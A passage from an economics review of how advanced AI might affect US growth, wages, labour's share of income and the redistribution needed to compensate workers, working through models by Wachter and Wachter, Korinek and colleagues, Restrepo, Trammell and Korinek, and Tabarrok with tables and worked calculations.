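The article's author, a sceptic who has debated the question for years, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model produces an explosion under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader who already favours one set has little reason to change. People's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. This explanation fits the tournament well, and it suggests that more models will not settle the question unless somebody measures their most important inputs, such as how fast companies automate tasks.

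Technologists and economists do not divide neatly on this question. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, superforecaster and member of the public all expected substantial AI progress by 2030 and US growth of about 2.5 percent a year. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to very rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, experts expected growth of only around 4 percent. For the next few years, the main disagreement is about how quickly capabilities turn into output.

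### What growth and adoption look like now

US output grew at an annual rate of 1.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1 percent markets had expected, according to *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. One quarter is weak evidence of a trend, but output shows no sign yet of a takeoff.

The article also reports that the investor Cathie Wood responded to this figure by predicting double-digit growth, because the use of AI tokens, the pieces of text that models process, had grown 25-fold in a year. But token use measures activity rather than the value it adds to GDP. In the late 1990s, for example, companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, much of which sat unused for years. Wood's own company, ARK Invest, assumes that productivity will grow 5 to 7 percent a year and the labour force 1 percent. Together, those imply economic growth of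 6 to 8 percent, well above anything in recent US history but short of double digits.

EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity* puts US productivity growth at about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s. But the improvement began when AI investment was still small, and just after a rise in business formation and job changes during the pandemic. Luck is more sceptical in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He finds that slower growth in labour inputs can account for the whole measured rise in multifactor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined), leaving none of it to attribute to better technology.

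AI adoption is widespread but shallow. McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold* reports that nearly 90 percent of companies regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, but only 37 percent attribute any effect on operating profit to it. A company counts as a user even if only one department uses AI, and companies may not know how AI has affected their profits. These figures are equally consistent with large gains arriving after a long delay and with large gains never arriving.

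The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that spending on data centres counts towards GDP immediately, while companies often record the cost of training models as an ordinary expense instead of an investment. GDP can therefore overstate what AI contributes now and miss part of what it does for productivity elsewhere.

### What companies are betting

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' spending as evidence of what they expect. It tracks Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which do most of the investing in AI infrastructure.

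| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The increase from 2025 to 2026 equals about 1.2 percent of US GDP. Its direct contribution to US growth is at most that much, because some of the spending happens abroad and much of the hardware is imported. If spending then stayed at its new level, it would add nothing further to growth.

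Wachter and Wachter then work out how productive AI would have to be for this spending to pay off. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the $155 billion spent in 2022 was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. The companies are on course to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, and so the required rise in the AI sector's productivity is

(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7-fold,

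where 0.75 and 1.75 allow for wear. They assume that another jump of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Chance | Extra output by 2030 | Extra growth per year over seven years | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 141 gigawatts |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.6% | 380 gigawatts |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8% | 1,020 gigawatts |

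Wachter and Wachter call the last case "singularity", but output would not double even over seven years. That case would also need about three times the power that Sytsma's source expects AI data centres to use in 2030. Wachter and Wachter's power figures assume that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $12.5 billion. At $40 billion, which they cite as a high estimate, the same investment would need only about 320 gigawatts.

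The 2.7-fold figure measures what investors must believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter note that the spending could be a bubble, or that each company could be building for a market only one can win. The 50 percent chances are an assumption meant to represent maximum uncertainty, so the table doesn't show how likely each outcome is. The model also holds output outside the AI sector fixed. AI could make other industries more productive or take money away from them, and the Richmond Fed reports some evidence that AI spending is already crowding out other investment.

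### What interest rates can tell us

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. In a standard model without risk,

real interest rate = discount rate + η × growth of consumption,

where η again measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a discount rate of 1 percent and an η of 1, growth of 2 percent implies a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 16 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that fear of extinction would also raise rates, since people who doubt they will survive have little reason to save. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that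 time or markets were badly wrong.

Long-term rates are not especially high now either. Wachter and Wachter put the yield on inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds at 2.7 percent in 2026. But in their model, AI booms raise the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, and the extra return investors demand from shares by about three points. People in the model can't be sure a boom will come, so they keep saving in case it doesn't.

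Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People who expect to buy more of the same goods have a reason to spend now, but those who expect entirely new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, might prefer to save for them.

A modest chance of explosive growth can also have only a limited effect on long-term bonds, because at worst such growth makes a bond worthless to somebody buying it today. A 20 percent chance of that lowers the bond's price by at most 20 percent, which adds no more than −ln(0.8) ÷ 30, or about 0.7 percentage points, to a 30-year yield. If the yield would otherwise be 2 percent, it could rise to 2.7 percent at most. Today's yield therefore makes it unlikely that investors are nearly certain of explosive growth, but they could still share the 20 percent chance implied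 by Moll's bet. Shorter bonds are a better test for the near future, because a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within ten years could add up to 2.2 points to a ten-year yield.

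## What would happen to wages and to labour's share of income?

The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If AI doubled output per worker while the labour share fell from 60 to 40 percent, the average wage would still rise by a third.

### Why wages can rise for years and then fall

Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. As machines take over tasks, more people compete for the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down. But if production still needs the remaining tasks, cheap machine work makes them more valuable, which pushes wages up. If machines supplied plans, bricks and windows almost for free, builders would want to put up many more houses and would compete for electricians to wire them.

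The table uses a small version of the model that Korinek and Suh (2024) developed in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do every task people can. Suppose one machine does as much as one worker at any task it can do, all tasks matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines can do a share *b* of the tasks and there are *K* machines per worker, then

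output per worker = 1 ÷ (*b*² ÷ *K* + (1 − *b*)²)

wage = (1 − *b*)² × (output per worker)².

These formulas apply until people have so few tasks left that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. After that, the wage is 1, the same as a machine earns.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage with 4 machines per worker | Labour share | Wage with 40 machines per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
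| 40% | 2.3 | 90% | 2.7 | 99% |
| 60% | 2.6 | 64% | 5.6 | 95% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 20% | 12.8 | 71% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 20% | 10.9 | 33% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 20% | 4.0 | 10% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 20% | 1.0 | 2% |

With four machines per worker, the wage peaks when machines can do about 55 percent of the tasks, while with 40 machines per worker it keeps rising until about 85 percent. If an economy went from 60 percent automation with four machines per worker to 90 percent with 40, the wage would quadruple and labour's share of income would halve. But at full automation the wage falls to 1 no matter how many machines there are, because production no longer needs people.

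### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do steadily harder tasks. If enough very hard tasks always remain, wages can rise forever. But the human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a limit to how hard human tasks can get. In that case machines eventually do all of them, and wages collapse however much people save and invest.

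They simulate four paths. The 20-year and five-year dates come from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

| Path | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Rise forever at about the past century's pace |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
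| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse much sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, then the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover and grow with output |

Growth on the two AGI paths is about ten times as fast as under business as usual, but wages do worst where growth is fastest. Wages can collapse even if machines never take over every task, as in the burst of automation. In that scenario, automation suddenly becomes possible in far more tasks than the existing machines can cover, so workers are no longer scarce. As the economy builds more machines, people become scarce again in the tasks that only they can do. Korinek concludes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that policy will have to adapt as events unfold, because the paths differ so much.

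The size of the collapse is much less certain than its cause. Trammell and Korinek point out that past data cannot separate how productive workers are from how heavily production depends on them. These data are therefore consistent with almost any wage after full automation.

Korinek and Suh also find that automating research would raise wages along with other incomes, while a shortage of minerals or other fixed resources would worsen the outlook for wages. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of "superstars" could earn more and more while most people's wages fell. Slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output.

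### The cost of an AI doing the same job

When buyers will accept the same work from a person or an AI, the cost of the AI sets a ceiling on the wage. This cost includes the return the machine's owner could have earned elsewhere:

ceiling per job = price of machine × (yearly depreciation + required return) ÷ workers replaced.

Binder's $30,000 robot replaces about four workers. If it loses 20 percent of its value each year and its owner requires a 10 percent return, the ceiling on wages is $2,250 a year per job, before electricity and repairs. If capital could earn 80 percent a year by building more factories, the ceiling would be $7,500. Faster growth raises the ceiling because using a robot to wait tables means giving up the factories it could have built. These figures are in today's prices, and if robots made most goods cheaper, $7,500 would buy more than it does now.

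Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what this ceiling implies when AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of in order to grow, from "supplementary" work. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its value won't keep rising as a result. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. People may also keep some supplementary jobs, but only because their wages there are lower than the cost of the computing needed to replace them.

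Wages stop growing with output, and the labour share tends to zero. In this model it can be no higher than

people's computing power ÷ (people's computing power + machines' computing power).

Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI workers if AI software were as efficient as the brain, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, the chips could run as many AI workers as there are people in the world, 8 billion, in eight years, and labour's share of income could then be at most 50 percent. Less than three years later, the limit would be 10 percent. If brains did a thousand times as much computing as Trammell and Korinek assume, which is near the top of Restrepo's range, each date would come about eight years later. These projections all require AI that can do every job by the dates given.

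In Restrepo's model, total wages nevertheless never fall below their level before AGI. He argues that a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If a competitive economy employs them outside that zone instead, their work must be worth at least as much as it would be inside it. This result applies to workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal.

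The argument also depends on labour and computing being the only scarce inputs. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the people in the zone also need land or other finite resources, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. They would also need buildings and tools, which most workers don't own and which could be very expensive to rent if capital earned 80 percent a year elsewhere.

How suddenly wages change depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, companies automate work gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful but the necessary software doesn't exist yet, wages can drop suddenly once it is developed. Suppose accountants prepare tax returns, audit companies and advise clients. Once AI does the returns and audits, all accountants can concentrate on advice, and their pay may rise if good advice is scarce. If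 AI then learns to give equally good advice, they have no other accounting work to move to, and their pay immediately falls to the cost of the AI.

### When does the labour share tend to zero?

Labour's share of income tends to zero if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is above one and machines keep multiplying. In a 2026 survey in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek find that this result holds under almost any standard assumptions, while the effect on wages is far less certain. The elasticity today is no higher than one, so the first condition is not met.

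If the number of workers is fixed and only machines improve, wages grow in proportion to output^(1/elasticity). The table starts with a wage of 1 and a labour share of 60 percent.

| Elasticity between people and machines | Wage after ten years of 10% growth | Labour share | Wage after ten years of 30% growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 60% | 13.8 | 60% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 37% | 3.7 | 16% |
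| 5 | 1.2 | 28% | 1.7 | 7% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1 | 23% | 1 | 4% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is greater than one but finite, faster growth raises wages but lowers labour's share of income. With an elasticity of 2, ten years of 30 percent growth raises wages almost fourfold and reduces labour's share by nearly three-quarters.

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same skills as everyone else, wages end up unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for them. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, though those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose.

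Wages can fall, however, if owners buy robots instead of equipment for workers. Owners will do this until both earn the same return, which leaves each worker with less equipment. In Trammell and Korinek's example, wages then rise only if workers' technology improves faster than α ÷ (1 − α) times the rate at which robots improve, where α is the share of income that goes to equipment in the part of the economy that employs people. With α at 0.4 and robots improving by 30 percent a year, workers' technology would have to improve by more than 20 percent a year.

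Scarce land holds wages down. If land takes 5 percent of income and only machines improve, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. If people and machines are perfect substitutes, wages fall, because both have to share the same land.

Rapid growth with a stable labour share is possible in one special case, where machines can build more machines without people and the elasticity of substitution in making consumer goods stays at exactly one. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on that precise value. They also doubt that new kinds of work could protect the labour share indefinitely. New jobs such as web development and data science have replaced some lost ones, but people have a limited set of abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do any new job too.

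### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

These long-run models are of little help in predicting the next few years. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulate the US economy month by month to the start of 2030. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Korinek, who co-wrote two of the works above, now works at Anthropic, and Restrepo sits on its Economic Advisory Council.

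The model has two groups of jobs. Cognitive jobs, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only these. AI either helps a worker with a task or does the task alone. The gain in productivity across the economy is roughly

labour share × tasks AI can affect × how often people use it for them × gain each time.

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, which represents a gain of 57 percent. GDP rises by more than this 3 percent because AI also attracts more capital.

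How much workers gain depends on how easily the economy can add that capital. If capital were available at its usual return, wages would rise by 5.5 percent in the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that the rental price of capital must rise by 1 percent to attract 3 percent more of it. Capital owners therefore keep part of the gain, and wages rise by only about 2 percent.

People who lose cognitive jobs look for work in both groups, but find it harder to get a job outside their own, since an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly. Each year they move halfway from their current level to the level at which every cognitive worker would have a job, and employers lay off some workers while wages adjust.

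Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026. Data on how people use Anthropic's Claude suggest that AI can affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks, and Census surveys suggest that people use it for those tasks about 10 percent of the time. AI therefore does about 1.4 percent of all work now. The values for 2030 are assumptions. GDP and wages in the table are relative to an economy without AI, which would grow by 2 percent a year.

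| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of those that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
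| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter in about four years while the average wage rises by nearly 10 percent. But nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and those who still have jobs earn slightly less than in 2026. Builders, care assistants and drivers, by contrast, earn a third more than they would without AI, because the rest of the economy has grown and they are scarce relative to demand.

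Their gain depends on robots not improving much. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. If capable robots arrived, their cost would limit wages in those jobs too. The model also leaves out any fall in consumer spending caused by job losses, and it assumes that people who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of their new one. Both simplifications make the results look better for workers.

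Growth could also be faster than in these scenarios. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because the model has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimates of AI's effect on the stock of ideas are probably a lower bound.

The fall in the labour share depends much less on assumptions about capital than the rise in wages does. In the extreme scenario, if capital responded only a third as strongly to higher returns, the average wage would be 9 percent below its path without AI instead of 10 percent above it. If capital were available without limit at its usual return, the average wage would be 30 percent above that path. The labour share would fall in both cases, to 41 percent in the first and 49 percent in the second.

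The split between lower pay and lost jobs is just as sensitive, in this case to how quickly wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42 percent, but hardly anyone would lose work for long, and cognitive unemployment would be 2.6 percent. If wages moved only a tenth of the way to their fully adjusted level each year, they would end up 3 percent above their path without AI, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

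Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios. Peter McCrory, a co-author, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that they "are not predetermined". An AI company may have an interest in making its technology look powerful, but readers can check the published equations and try other values in the company's online tool, *What will our economic future look like?*

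### What the American public expects

The paper also reports an August 2026 survey in which 10,980 US adults predicted when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030. People would use it for 40 percent of the work it could do, and it would cut the time for that work by about a third and work alone about half the time. A displaced worker would need eight months to find a new job. Opinions varied widely, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and 40 percent thinking it never would.

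Korinek and colleagues ran each person's survey answers through the model. The median results were GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, a labour share of 57 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, all close to the substantial scenario. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 3,259 people answered all five questions and the model used the substantial scenario's values for everything the survey didn't ask about, including how easily capital grows. Public opinion is also a poor guide to what AI will do.

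### Would people still pay for human work?

The ceiling on wages applies only if buyers will accept the work from a machine. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps for people even when machines could do them, such as priest and judge. If there are enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing even after full automation becomes technically possible. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and oversight of AI as work that people may want a person to do.

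Baumol's cost disease would help these workers by making human company, teaching and live music more expensive relative to machine-made goods. If output were ten times today's and just 10 percent of total spending went to human services, workers would earn more in total than they do now, as long as nearly all of that money went to wages.

Restrepo doubts that many buyers would insist on a person. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". He thinks enough computing power could make up for that lack, so the cost of the AI would still cap wages for such work, though perhaps at a high level. This is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but much less so for a football match or a religious service, where the people taking part are much of what the buyer is paying for.

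Even if demand for human work lasts, it might not provide good jobs for everyone. If most office workers moved into childcare and live performance, they would push down pay there unless demand grew at least as quickly as the number of workers. Audiences also tend to favour a few star performers, so most artists could be poor even if total spending on the arts were high.

Trammell and Korinek note that spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, though engines replaced them for most purposes long ago. But even if spending on human work stayed constant, a tenfold rise in output would cut its share of income by 90 percent. The labour share would fall towards zero unless people kept spending a fixed part of their growing income on one another's work. Nobody knows whether they would, because no society has yet been able to buy nearly everything else from machines.

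## How much redistribution would each growth rate require?

Workers' total income is GDP multiplied by the labour share, so a small share of a large economy can be worth as much as a large share of a small one. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, uses this to argue that compensating workers could be surprisingly cheap even if AI takes over most of their work, as long as AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

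### The break-even share

Tabarrok, an economist, starts from an economy without AI, in which output per person grows 2 percent a year and workers receive 60 percent of it. Suppose AI raises growth to *g* for *T* years. Workers as a group then earn exactly what they would have earned without AI if

labour share × (1 + *g*)^*T* = 0.60 × 1.02^*T*.

The break-even labour share is therefore

0.60 × (1.02 ÷ (1 + *g*))^*T*.

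With any larger share, workers as a group are better off than without AI.

| Growth per year | Break-even share after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 57% | 52% | 45% |
| 10% | 52% | 41% | 28% |
| 30% | 37% | 18% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 16% | 2.1% | 0.07% |

After ten years of 10 percent growth, for example, the economy is 2.1 times as large as it would have been without AI, so 28 percent of it is worth as much as 60 percent of the smaller economy.

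The starting share of 60 percent is a round number. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American workers' share of income was already at a record low before the AI boom. If that share would have fallen to 55 percent within ten years without AI, the break-even share at 10 percent growth would be 26 percent instead of 28.

Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would raise growth and lower the labour share together, so very fast growth with a labour share near 60 percent is unlikely. Slow growth with a collapsing labour share is easier to imagine, and redistribution would be more expensive in that case.

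### Two aims, two very different bills

As a severe test, suppose the labour share falls to 5 percent within ten years. In Restrepo's (2025) model it eventually tends to zero, but according to Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, that can happen only if machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or the return on capital stays high enough for capital to outgrow labour forever.

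The transfer needed to restore workers' income is the break-even share minus the 5 percent of GDP that workers already receive. A government could instead keep workers' share of income at 60 percent, which would require a transfer of 60 − 5 = 55 percent of GDP.

| Growth per year | Transfer that restores workers' income, share of GDP | Transfer that restores their 60 percent share | GDP compared with no AI |
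|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 55% | 55% | the same |
| 5% | 40% | 55% | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 23% | 55% | 2.1 times |
| 30% | 0.3% | 55% | 11 times |
| 100% | 0% | 55% | 840 times |

Faster growth makes a fixed standard of living cheaper to guarantee, but it doesn't reduce the cost of keeping relative shares the same. If output doubled every year for ten years, workers as a group received 5 percent of total income, and nobody redistributed anything, workers would earn 70 times as much as without AI, while owners of capital and land would receive about 2,000 times as much.

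Tabarrok applies the absolute standard to three views of AI. In the first, which follows Acemoglu, AI is too unproductive to replace much labour profitably. In the second, automation also creates new tasks for people. In the third, which follows Amodei, AI displaces three-quarters of labour income. The table's last column adds the relative standard.

| View | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer that restores income | Transfer that restores the 60 percent share |
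|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 3.4% of GDP |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | none | 8.6% |
| Optimistic technologist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% | 37.1% |

Tabarrok finds the 5.3 percent the most surprising result, because workers in that case receive less than a quarter of GDP. But a transfer of that size leaves workers no better off than if AI had never existed, and owners keep everything AI adds. Letting workers' income grow 5 percent a year instead means replacing 1.02 with 1.05 in the formula. At 10 percent economic growth and a labour share of 5 percent, this raises the transfer from 23 to 33 percent of GDP.

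The right aim depends on why inequality matters. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, distinguish the danger that people can't earn a decent living from the danger that inequality rises even though many well-paid jobs remain. An absolute guarantee addresses only the first. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that a shift of income from labour to capital could also threaten democracy and cause unrest. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* adds concerns about inheritance and who has influence over the future, and points out that a labour share stuck below 5 percent would be nearly as worrying on those grounds as a share of zero. Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow without end unless somebody finds a remedy, and they see no obvious one.

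People who care mainly about poverty can reasonably reply that a family 70 times richer than it would have been has little to complain about. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* accepts that even tiny transfers might make the poor very comfortable, but warns that cheap AI labour would weaken a major reason for governments to look after their citizens. If so, reducing poverty may also require limiting inequality, because people with a tiny share of income might lack the power to secure even a small transfer.

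### If the jobs go first

The ten-year figures give growth plenty of time to build up. Suppose instead that the labour share falls to 30 percent within two years while the economy grows 10 percent a year. The transfer needed to restore workers' income in the second year is

0.60 × (1.02 ÷ 1.10)² − 0.30 ≈ 0.22,

or 22 percent of GDP. That is nearly two and a half times what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. A fall this steep would be almost four times as fast as the one in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

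If the labour share then stays at 30 percent, the need for transfers ends after

ln(0.60 ÷ 0.30) ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ 1.02) years.

| Growth per year | Transfer in year 2, share of GDP | Year 5 | Year 10 | Years until no transfer is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 30% | 30% | never |
| 5% | 27% | 22% | 15% | 24 |
| 10% | 22% | 11% | none | 9 |
| 30% | 7% | none | none | 3 |
| 100% | none | none | none | 1 |

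Tabarrok's case at 10 percent growth could therefore require an enormous redistribution programme in year two, even if it looks manageable in year ten. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the timing is also bad for tax revenue, because most of it comes from taxing work.

A government could borrow in the early years and repay the debt from later growth. If the labour share fell evenly to 30 percent over the first two years and the interest rate equalled the 10 percent growth rate, borrowing the full cost of the transfers would create a debt of about 92 percent of GDP by year nine. Countries have carried similarly large debts, but lenders would have to believe early on that the growth would last.

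### Losses that the total hides

Workers' total income can stay the same while many individuals lose most of theirs. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the fall in labour's share and the rise in GDP almost exactly cancel, so workers as a group need no transfer under Tabarrok's formula.

Korinek and colleagues calculate that total pay in cognitive jobs is 31 percent lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs rises by nearly the same amount. Restoring cognitive workers' income would cost about 9 percent of GDP a year. The economy gains almost three times what these workers lose, so everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off after paying for the transfers. Korinek and colleagues add that transfers on this scale have never followed a technological change. American regions that lost industries to Chinese imports, for instance, mostly went uncompensated.

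Tabarrok (2026) replies in a follow-up, *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, that this makes the problem look harder than it is. A retiring accountant doesn't have to become a nurse if a young person trains as a nurse instead of an accountant. This is a good point when change is slow. If careers last 40 years, about 25 percent of workers retire in ten years, enough to cover the 21.5 percent fall in cognitive jobs without layoffs. But in the scenario the fall takes only three and a half years, and about 9 percent of workers would retire in that time. Tabarrok accepts that retirements and new workers choosing other fields would not help much by 2030.

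He also notes that governments have expanded income support quickly before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP after abolishing slavery. Both are smaller than 9 percent. The pandemic benefits also ended with the emergency, and the British payment was a single settlement with a rich and influential group.

He also replies that governments could compensate workers by taxing consumption instead of work. If workers receive 45 percent of income and do 45 percent of the spending, each dollar of tax moved from work to consumption saves them 55 cents. This works less well as the labour share falls, because there is less payroll tax to replace. Federal payroll taxes bring in about 6 percent of GDP, or a tenth of labour income. With a labour share of 22.9 percent, the same rates would raise only 2.3 percent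 of GDP, and replacing them would save workers about 1.8 percent of GDP. That is a third of the 5.3 percent of GDP they would need in the optimistic technologist's case, and it would do nothing for people with no job.

Tabarrok would also share out the remaining work. Forty percent unemployment and a three-day week cut working hours by the same amount, and Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) reports that he proposes an "AI dividend" of extra public holidays. If total labour income held steady, halving everyone's hours would double hourly pay. But people can share only work they can do. In the extreme scenario, building, care and driving are short of workers, so shorter hours for electricians would create few openings for former accountants.

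Tabarrok used the published code to extend the scenarios to ten years and found that workers as a whole needed a transfer only in the modest scenario. This is weaker evidence than the results for 2030 because the model leaves out capable robots. Over ten years, such robots could remove the pay rises in physical work that keep total labour income up.

Workers also receive income from capital, which reduces the transfer required. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a forecast that, if AI progresses extremely fast, the richest tenth of Americans will own 80 percent of wealth by 2050. Suppose workers own the remaining fifth of capital. Without AI, they would receive 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 68 percent of income. After ten years of 10 percent growth, 32 percent of GDP would be worth as much as that 68 percent. If the labour share were 5 percent, workers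 would receive 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 24 percent from wages and capital together, so the transfer would be 8 percent of GDP instead of 23. But workers with no savings, who are the most exposed to losing a job, would have no capital income.

### If GDP grows in things workers don't buy

Tabarrok's formula assumes that workers' cost of living rises no faster than prices in general. But GDP could grow mostly in computing, robots and factories while rent and food become relatively more expensive. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests that the relative prices of energy, food and housing may rise, especially where supply depends on land or other things nobody can produce more of.

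Suppose workers spend a fifth of their income on goods in fixed supply, and the price of those goods rises in proportion to the extra GDP that AI creates. To buy what they would have bought without AI, workers then need a share of income equal to

0.8 × break-even share + 0.2 × 60%.

| Growth per year for ten years | Share workers need, ordinary formula | Share they need if a fifth of spending is on fixed goods | Transfer if the labour share is 5% |
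|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 48% | 43% of GDP |
| 10% | 28% | 35% | 30% |
| 30% | 5.3% | 16% | 11% |
| 100% | 0.07% | 12% | 7% |

However fast the economy grows, workers now need at least 12 percent of its income. This is the strongest objection to the idea that enough growth makes compensating workers almost free, and neither of Tabarrok's posts addresses it. An absolute standard that includes a home in a particular city is partly relative, because workers have to outbid richer people for the home.

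The example is deliberately harsh, because people could move somewhere cheaper or live in taller buildings, and those who own their homes would gain from higher land prices. The minimum would fall in proportion to the share of spending that goes to fixed goods. If that share were a tenth, the minimum would be 6 percent of income.

### Could the transfer slow growth?

A transfer that pays for consumption leaves less to invest. In the one-good economy used earlier to illustrate Binder's calculation, growth equals the share of output reinvested divided by 1.1, minus 0.1 for wear. Suppose workers consume all their income and owners reinvest all of theirs. With a labour share of 5 percent and no transfers, output grows at 0.95 ÷ 1.1 − 0.1 = 0.76 a year and doubles every 11 months. If a transfer raises workers' share to 60 percent of output, growth falls to 0.26 a year and output doubles every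 32 months.

Workers would receive far more at first with the transfer, but after about five years, 5 percent of the faster economy would be worth more than 60 percent of the slower one. A relative guarantee could therefore be very costly, even for the people it is supposed to help. An absolute guarantee avoids most of this conflict at very high growth rates because the transfer shrinks quickly and soon ends.

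How much investment a transfer displaces depends on what people do with the money. Real owners consume part of their income, so it would displace less than in this example. Workers could also receive shares in companies instead of cash and leave some of the profits invested.

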